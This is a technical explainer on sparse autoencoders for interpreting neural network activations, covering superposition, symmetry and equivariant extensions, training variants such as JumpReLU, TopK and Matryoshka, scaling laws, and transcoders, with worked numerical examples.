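# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in neural networks, and their extension to networks with symmetry

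## Why network activations are hard to read, and what symmetry adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to find out what the larger one represents. It takes the intermediate numbers that the larger network computes and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can name, such as a legal citation, a closing bracket or a triangle. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Most of the work so far concerns language models, but a smaller body of work applies SAEs to networks that process images, molecules and proteins. These data have symmetries, a complication that text mostly lacks. For example, rotating a photograph of a galaxy doesn't change which galaxy it shows.

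### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each of a layer's outputs is called a neuron, and their values for one input make up the layer's activation. In a language model, a layer has one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the network has extracted from the input.

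Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. It works for some neurons, such as those in some vision models that respond to curves and little else. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Brains seem to have them too. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" that neuroscientists found in a human patient also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

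In some layers, it doesn't make sense to start by interpreting single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply a model's word vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next layer's weights. Every coordinate would change, but the model would behave identically. The same holds for a language model's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the axes of such a space to mean anything. Where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, the axes do differ from other directions, and it is at least reasonable to ask what a neuron represents.

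### More features than dimensions

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual alternative is the feature, a property that the network itself represents. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats neurons as coordinates that the architecture supplies, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Elhage and colleagues considered three more precise definitions. They found "any function of the input" too broad, since it would count a mixture of cat and car as a feature, and "any property a human understands" too narrow, because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has noticed yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still treats the definition as an open problem.

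The superposition hypothesis would explain why features don't match up with individual neurons. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap, when one feature is present, others look slightly present as well. This interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time.

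Two dimensions are enough to see this. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a layer with two neurons that has to hold three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1. They assign the directions

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

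which are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To store a colour, scale each arrow by the amount of its colour and add the results. The first neuron is now polysemantic, since all three colours move it.

Activations become ambiguous when red, green and blue can all be present at once. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so they can't be told apart from the activation. For salmon, the first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and green and blue cancel in the second. If at most two of red, green and blue ever occur together, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one colour, but this restriction rules out white as well as salmon.

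The same picture shows interference between features. A later layer can measure red by taking the dot product of the activation with the red direction, and it can measure green and blue the same way. For pure red, the red reading is 1 and the green and blue readings are each −1/2, which a ReLU turns into zero. When full red and full green are both present, the red reading drops to 1/2 because the green arrow points partly away from the red one. The readings are therefore correct when only one feature is active, but two active features distort each other's readings.

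Ivanitskiy and colleagues chose their three directions by hand, but Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. So superposition occurs in at least some trained networks, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over from toy models to real ones.

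Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, in some cases allowing only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly when A occurs and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, and therefore the polysemantic neuron. Superposition is still a good explanation of polysemanticity, but some recent studies find neurons more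 usable as units of analysis than it would suggest.

### Activations as sparse sums

The colour example also relies on an assumption about how features combine: the activation is the sum of the feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. For an input $x$ with activation $\psi(x)$,

$$\psi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} z_i(x)\, d_i .$$

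Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the coefficient $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the input $x$. The coefficients are never negative, and almost all of them are zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes "almost all" precise by allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients for any input. The hypothesis concerns how the network represents features. The activation is linear in the coefficients, but computing them, for example to determine whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take any amount of non-linear computation.

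A network can store a feature along a direction without the next layer being able to read it cleanly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. The next layer can still recover "cat" perfectly by measuring along a different direction, one at right angles to "happy". With three colours in a plane, the third colour cannot be recovered this way, because no direction in the plane is at right angles to both green and blue.

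*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features are the best description of every concept, from a weaker one, that linear directions are effective units of representation. For the weaker version, it cites simple classifiers that read many concepts from activations, single directions that change a model's behaviour when added, and SAE results. It also finds substantial evidence that some representations are not linear, which counts against the strong version. Using SAE results as support is a little circular, since an SAE outputs a sum of directions whether or not the network's own representations are linear.

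The search for such sums predates these networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They described each 16-by-16-pixel patch of a nature photograph as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns, and penalised both errors in the sum and spreading activity over many patterns. The learned patterns resembled the cells' preferred edges. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case relevant to superposition, where the patterns outnumber the effective dimensions of the input. Researchers had applied sparse coding to language models by 2021, and in 2022, prompted by *Toy Models of Superposition*, the AI safety company Conjecture tried a very simple version. Its interim report, *Taking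 features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, describes a one-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. The autoencoder recovered the known features of artificial data, which somewhat surprised the researchers, but its results on a small language model were hard to interpret. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions.

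### What a quarter turn does

None of this accounts for inputs that are transformed versions of one another. For example, if a picture has a triangle in its upper left corner pointing up, and you rotate the picture 90 degrees clockwise, the triangle moves to the upper right corner and points right.

The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called $C_4$. A group of transformations is a set in which doing one member after another gives a member, doing nothing is a member, and each member can be undone by a member. The group's action is the rule for what each turn does to a picture, which here means where it moves every pixel. The four pictures that the turns produce from the original are its orbit. A picture with only a plus sign in its exact centre would have an orbit of one, because every turn leaves it unchanged.

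The answer to "Does the picture contain a triangle?" is the same all the way round the orbit, so it is invariant: $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every turn $g$. The answer to "Which way does the triangle point?" changes predictably with each turn, since a clockwise quarter turn changes "up" to "right" in every picture. This answer is equivariant: $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$, where $g$ acts on pixels on the left side of the equation and on compass directions on the right. Invariance is the special case in which the turn does nothing to the answer. Many quantities are neither invariant nor equivariant, such as the number of black pixels in the left half of the picture, which changes under a quarter turn in a way that can't be worked out from the old number alone.

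Whether an image contains a triangle is an invariant fact, but an ordinary network isn't guaranteed to have an invariant activation for it. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so rotating the triangle changes which weights apply to it and produces different sums. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, which helps when the triangle moves sideways. But a filter that matches a horizontal edge doesn't match a vertical one, so rotating the triangle can still change the activations.

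In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) measured how much rotating an image changes a network's activations, using artificial images that each contain four of eight possible shapes. They used the original image's activation as the prediction for the rotated image and calculated how much of the variance this explained. The result was about 18% for a convolutional network, 67% for a fully connected network, 95% for a vision transformer pretrained on a large photograph collection, and 78% for a network trained on blood-cell images. An invariant network would score 100%, so none of these networks is invariant, though some come much closer than others.

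An SAE has to reconstruct its input activations. If triangles pointing up, right, down and left produce four different activations, an ordinary SAE may need four directions to represent them, and eight shapes may take 32 directions instead of eight. Smaller rotation steps can increase the number further. The four triangle directions may be accurate, since the network may well process an upright triangle differently from an inverted one, but the dictionary doesn't record that they represent the same shape rotated. If rotating the shape changes the activations by a fixed rule, a dictionary could in principle store one triangle direction and the rule. Erdogan and Lucic assume that such a rule exists and is approximately linear.

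### Four claims about a latent

Whether the dictionary with four triangles is worse than the dictionary with one depends on what it is for, and here the literature on SAEs has often run different questions together. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, pull four of them apart. Suppose an SAE has a latent, one entry in its code, that somebody has labelled "triangle". The label could come with any of these claims:

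1. Recovery: the latent's direction matches a feature that really generated the activations.
2. Meaningful description: the word "triangle" predicts when the latent will be active, including on new pictures and on near misses such as arrowheads.
3. Faithfulness: the network itself uses this variable when it computes its output.
4. Usefulness: the latent helps with some task, such as sorting pictures or changing what the network does.

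Each of these needs its own evidence. Researchers can check recovery directly only on artificial data, where they chose the true features themselves. Real networks have no agreed list of true features to compare against, and a small reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has found them, because quite different dictionaries can reproduce the same activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that neither superposition nor the linear representation hypothesis, even if true, guarantees that a particular trained dictionary has found the intended features.

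The gap between usefulness and faithfulness is the least intuitive, and a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues illustrates it. A network's activation has three coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate distinguishes A from B but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs. Only the third accounts for the difference in output. Suppose a researcher picks the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies A's component along it into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes the inputs and the edit controls the output, yet the edit leaves the third coordinate, the only one the network was using, unchanged. The opposite error is also possible, because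 if a network computes the same thing along two routes, deleting a feature it uses may not change the output.

The usefulness of a latent also depends on the task. Latents that indicate a text's language help with controlling a model's output language, but hinder matching documents by meaning across languages. Similarly, latents that ignore orientation would help an astronomer sort galaxies by type, but would be little help in studying how the network represents a galaxy's orientation.

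## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers choose a place in an already trained network, run a large collection of inputs through the network with its weights frozen, and record the activation at that place for every token or image. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 because they expected it to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens.

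Training penalises squared errors, so the scale of the recorded activations matters. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of two directions, one stretched by a factor of 100 and the other unchanged. An error of the same original size then counts 10,000 times as much in the stretched direction, so training concentrates on reducing errors in that direction. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before training, which stops large activations from dominating small ones but doesn't make all directions count equally.

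### One training step

Write $h$ for an activation of $n$ numbers and $z$ for its code of $m$ numbers, one for each latent, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The encoder turns $h$ into $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input, takes the dot product of the result with one direction per latent (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adds a bias for each latent. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of these sums, called pre-activations, to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining coefficient $z_i$ by its latent's direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then sums the results and adds the offset back. A latent's encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction,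 which helps when features overlap.

In the early design of Bricken and colleagues, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

Here is one step for an activation $h = (4, 1)$ and four latents with the directions

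$$d_1 = (1,\,0),\quad d_2 = (0.6,\,0.8),\quad d_3 = (-0.6,\,0.8),\quad d_4 = (0,\,-1).$$

Suppose the encoder uses the same four directions, each latent has a bias of −2, the offset is zero and $\lambda = 0.5$.

1. Encode. The dot products of $h$ with the four directions are 4, 3.2, −1.6 and −1. Adding the bias gives pre-activations of 2, 1.2, −3.6 and −3.
2. Apply the sparsity rule. The ReLU removes the negative numbers, so the code is $z = (2,\,1.2,\,0,\,0)$.
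3. Decode. The reconstruction is $2\,(1, 0) + 1.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.72,\,0.96)$.
4. Compute the loss. The reconstruction misses by $(1.28,\,0.04)$, so the squared error is $1.28^2 + 0.04^2 = 1.64$. The penalty is $0.5 \times 3.2 = 1.6$, and the loss is 3.24.
5. Update. Gradient descent moves each active latent's direction towards the missing part, in proportion to its coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.01, $d_2$ moves by $0.01 \times 2 \times 1.2 \times (1.28,\,0.04)$ to about $(0.631,\,0.801)$. Rescaling it to length one gives $(0.619,\,0.786)$. The encoder's weights and the biases change in the same step.

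Latents 3 and 4 don't change in this example, because their coefficients are zero and the ReLU is flat below zero. In practice, each update averages over a batch of thousands of activations (131,072 in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments). A latent that is inactive on every input never receives an update, a problem that gets worse as dictionaries grow.

The rescaling in the last step prevents the SAE from lowering the L1 penalty without making the code sparser. If the decoder doubled the length of every direction and the encoder halved every coefficient, the reconstruction would stay the same but the penalty would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every decoder direction at length one. The alternative is to multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction. SAEs without an L1 penalty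 don't have this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that normalising the decoder still slightly reduced the error of these SAEs.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Sparsity has a simple measure. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients, averaged over many inputs, and the code in the example has two.

For accuracy, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE with a crude alternative that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$:

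$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2} .$$

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 16.4 from their mean, an SAE with an average squared reconstruction error of 1.64 has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1.64/16.4 = 0.1, so it explains 90% of the variance.

A small error can still raise the language model's loss a lot if it falls in a direction that later layers depend on. Researchers therefore also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ while the model is running and measure how much its next-token loss rises. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, but 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros in place of the activation. The reconstruction then raises the loss by 0.2. Some papers instead report the "loss recovered", which here is $1 - 0.2/9.0$, or about 98%.

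That percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because wiping out the residual stream harms the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

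One remedy is to train on the model's behaviour directly. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models. They fine-tuned a few of the SAEs with an extra loss term that penalises the difference between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

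Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for each possible activation. Such an SAE would be useless, so reconstruction measures are best for comparing SAEs of the same width and sparsity.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

Researchers want a low L0 (the number of nonzero coefficients), but gradient descent can't minimise a count directly. Lowering a coefficient from 2 to 1.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The L1 penalty falls as a coefficient shrinks, so gradient descent can minimise it, but it penalises large coefficients more than small ones.

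*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows how the sparsity penalty shrinks coefficients, using a single latent as an example. Suppose the activation is 1, so that a coefficient of 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. The loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best coefficient is 1/2, so the SAE represents the feature at half its true strength. This shrinkage is general because the squared error is almost flat near the correct value, while the penalty falls at a constant rate as the coefficient gets smaller, so reducing the coefficient slightly always lowers the loss.

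Gao and colleagues tested how much it helps to correct the coefficients after training. They kept each trained SAE's decoder and set of active latents fixed and searched for better coefficients. In ReLU SAEs, the best coefficients were larger on average, as expected from shrinkage. Using these coefficients reduced the error, but closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty. So the penalty seems to lead to worse directions or a worse choice of latents too.

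The biases in the worked example cause a related problem. Without the bias of −2, latents 1 and 2 would have strengths 4 and 3.2. Because their directions overlap, the sum would overshoot to $(5.92,\,2.56)$, with a squared error of 6.12. The bias prevents this, but it also lowers the coefficient of latent 1 by 2. A better rule would drop latent 2 and keep latent 1 at 4. The code would then be $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction $(4, 0)$, with half as many active latents and a squared error of 1, down from the original 1.64. The designs that followed all do this in some form, choosing which latents are active without reducing the strength of the ones they keep.

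### Learned thresholds: Gated and JumpReLU

A Gated SAE has two paths through its encoder. One decides whether each latent is on, and the other decides how strong it is:

$$z = \mathbb 1\big[W_{\text{gate}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The first factor is 1 or 0 for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, a gate bias of −3.5 and a magnitude bias of 0 would produce the code $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. The two paths share the same directions to save parameters and differ only in their learned scales and biases.

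The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. But the gate is an on-off switch, which has no slope, so the reconstruction error can't train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations and add a third loss term, which measures the error in reconstructing the activation from that same positive part. This extra reconstruction raises the compute for a training step by 50%. For a fair comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents, and the Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Researchers still have to set $\lambda$ by trial.

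*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) simplified this to one path with a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Its JumpReLU function leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so it penalises L0 directly.

This brings back the missing slope. For one input, nudging a threshold usually changes nothing, and occasionally switches a latent on or off. Averaged over many inputs, though, the loss does change smoothly, because a few inputs always lie close to the threshold. The slope of the average loss is

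$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb E[\,I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i) .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often it falls right at the threshold, and $I_i$ is the reconstruction accuracy lost when the latent switches off there. If $I_i$ averages less than $\lambda$ over those borderline inputs, training raises the threshold, and if it averages more, training lowers it. The threshold settles where the average equals $\lambda$.

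Training estimates the slope using only inputs whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold. The researcher chooses the window's width. If it's too narrow, the estimate is noisy, and if it's too wide, the estimate is biased. Otherwise JumpReLU takes little compute, since it requires no second reconstruction and treats each latent separately. Reaching a particular L0 takes several runs with different values of $\lambda$, unless the researcher rewrites the penalty to target that L0.

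On Google's Gemma 2 9B, at the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Five human raters found latents from all three about equally interpretable. Compared with Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

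### A set number of latents: TopK and BatchTopK

In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher chooses $k$, and the encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error alone, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune and no penalty to shrink the coefficients. With $k = 1$, the worked example without its biases gives the code $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. Finding the largest entries requires a partial sort, which takes more computation than comparing each entry with a threshold.

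Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK to language models, found that it reconstructed activations of the small language model GPT-2 better than ReLU at the same sparsity and about as well as Gated. The advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. They also found that an SAE trained with one value of $k$ has a higher error when many more latents are allowed to be active, as though it had overfitted to that value. Adding a second, lightly weighted error term computed with $4k$ latents fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at $k$.

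The other weakness is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead fix only the average number per token across a batch. Suppose $k = 2$, and a batch has two tokens, one with positive pre-activations of 9, 7 and 5 and the other with 4 and 1. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token, and 4 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In a trained SAE, the number of latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker at the beginning of a text, which carries little information, used very few.

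*Priors in Time* (2025) rewrites each of these rules as a penalty on active latents, weighted by $\lambda$. It shows that TopK amounts to using a different $\lambda$ for every input, while BatchTopK uses one $\lambda$ for the whole batch. Under BatchTopK, a latent must therefore improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the same penalty on every input where it is active.

A token's code shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the smallest coefficient kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. A BatchTopK SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, and the two differ only in how they set that threshold during training.

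Neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU was better in every comparison. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error and raised the model's loss less at every sparsity tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it again reconstructed better, but it raised the loss less only at $k = 16$. With 32 or 64 active latents, JumpReLU raised the loss less. BatchTopK has a clearer practical advantage, since the researcher can choose the average L0 in advance instead of searching for a setting that produces it.

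### Nested dictionaries: Matryoshka

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss and can use any of these sparsity rules. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent such as "comma" takes over part of the work of a general one such as "punctuation mark". They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few more, and so on up to the full dictionary:

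$$\mathcal L = \sum_{s \in \mathcal M} \big\lVert h - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:s}\, z_{1:s} + b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The set $\mathcal M$ holds the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in the main experiment. The earliest latents are used in all five reconstructions, while the last ones are used only in the reconstruction from the largest dictionary. Training therefore tends to place directions that help on many inputs in the early positions. A "punctuation mark" latent has to stay active on commas because the smallest dictionary may not contain a "comma" latent.

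The researcher fixes the sizes of the nested groups of latents, and training determines which latents end up in the early positions. Using five nested reconstructions lengthened training by about 50%. At 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, against 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but its measured absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49. It also isolated individual concepts better. Accuracy measures can therefore mislead, since variance explained alone would rank the Matryoshka SAE lower. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs, or two sparsity levels, will produce the same general latents.

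### Dead latents

A latent is dead when it no longer activates on any input. The cut-off varies; Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures. They also cite an SAE from the AI company Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste compute and make the SAE's usable dictionary much smaller than its nominal width.

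An older remedy is resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) still uses it in an SAE with 1,024 latents, resampling at most 2% of them every ten passes through the data.

Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They initialise each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. They also add an auxiliary loss, which uses the most strongly responding dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error $h - \hat h$ left by the active latents. The error of this second reconstruction is added to the main loss, usually with a weight of 1/32. Dead latents therefore receive updates that move them towards what the active latents fail to reconstruct. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute,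 and only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

### Dictionary width and scaling laws

A wider dictionary has more directions to choose from, so it can reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. For TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, a formula in the number of latents $m$ and the number active $k$ fits the normalised error, which is the FVU:

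$$L(m,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

with $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_m = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$.

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. With $k = 32$, it is proportional to about $m^{-0.16}$, so ten times as many latents reduce it by roughly 30%. The second term doesn't depend on $m$. It is about 0.20 for $k = 32$, so the total error stays above that however wide the dictionary is. Under the formula, widening the dictionary 128 times, from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, lowers the total error from about 0.42 to 0.30, a little over half of the reduction possible through width alone.

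Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor exists because activations may contain other structure, or plain noise, that a sparse sum of directions captures badly. This matters for the linear representation hypothesis, but the fit can't distinguish such structure from noise. The formula holds only while $k$ is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions.

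Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed more latents to reach the same error at a given $k$, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The training data needed grew with the number of latents $m$, roughly as $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar laws outside language model layers, for vectors that summarise whole scientific abstracts. Error was proportional to $m^{-0.12}$ for astronomy papers and $m^{-0.13}$ for computer science papers.

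A wider dictionary doesn't always have better latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most SAE designs got worse on many tests of latent quality as the dictionary grew, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly held steady or improved.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the network. It doesn't describe how the network got from one point to the next. A transcoder tries to, by predicting a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in each layer of a language model. If $h$ is the MLP's input and $y(h)$ its output, the transcoder computes

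$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert y(h) - \hat y\rVert_2^2$ with one of the usual sparsity rules. The only change from an SAE is the target.

Transcoders make it easier to trace computations through several layers. An active latent in an early transcoder adds its direction to the residual stream, and a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder directions. If we hold the model's attention patterns constant, the early latent contributes its activation times a fixed number to a later latent's pre-activation. With SAEs, the original MLPs would still be between the two latents, and because MLPs are non-linear, the effect would depend on everything else that is active.

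A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,h$ to the output, so the latents don't have to approximate the parts of the MLP that behave linearly. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the error at a given L0. However, anything that passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ no longer appears in the sparse code.

The same feature may persist through many layers, and separate SAEs would find it repeatedly. A crosscoder addresses this by joining the activations from several sites into one long vector and learning a single code for all of them. Each latent has one coefficient shared across sites and a separate decoder direction for each site. The sites can be different layers or different models, and group crosscoders extend the idea to transformed copies of an input.

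In an unrestricted crosscoder, a latent could use information from layer 20 to reconstruct layer 5, which doesn't help explain how the model computes anything. McDougall and colleagues therefore let each latent read from only one layer and write to that layer and later ones. They do the same for MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which read the inputs of many MLPs and predict their outputs. These models take a lot of compute to train because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers, so they initialize them from trained single-layer models to save time.

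### Designs in current use

All Gemma Scope 2 models use JumpReLU and a version of the Matryoshka loss, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, which removes most of the trial and error in choosing $\lambda$. A second penalty discourages latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues also normalise the decoder after every update and start the encoder as a copy of it, as Gao and colleagues did. They experimented with BatchTopK but released only JumpReLU SAEs. Google DeepMind recommends a width of about 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active, for most people looking for features.

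Smaller projects often choose BatchTopK because it lets them set L0 directly instead of tuning a sparsity penalty to reach it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for language models, and *VFUSE* (2026) uses it to study virulence in proteins. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines it with the Matryoshka loss, while Xiao and Wilson use plain TopK. L1 penalties have largely disappeared from this recent work.

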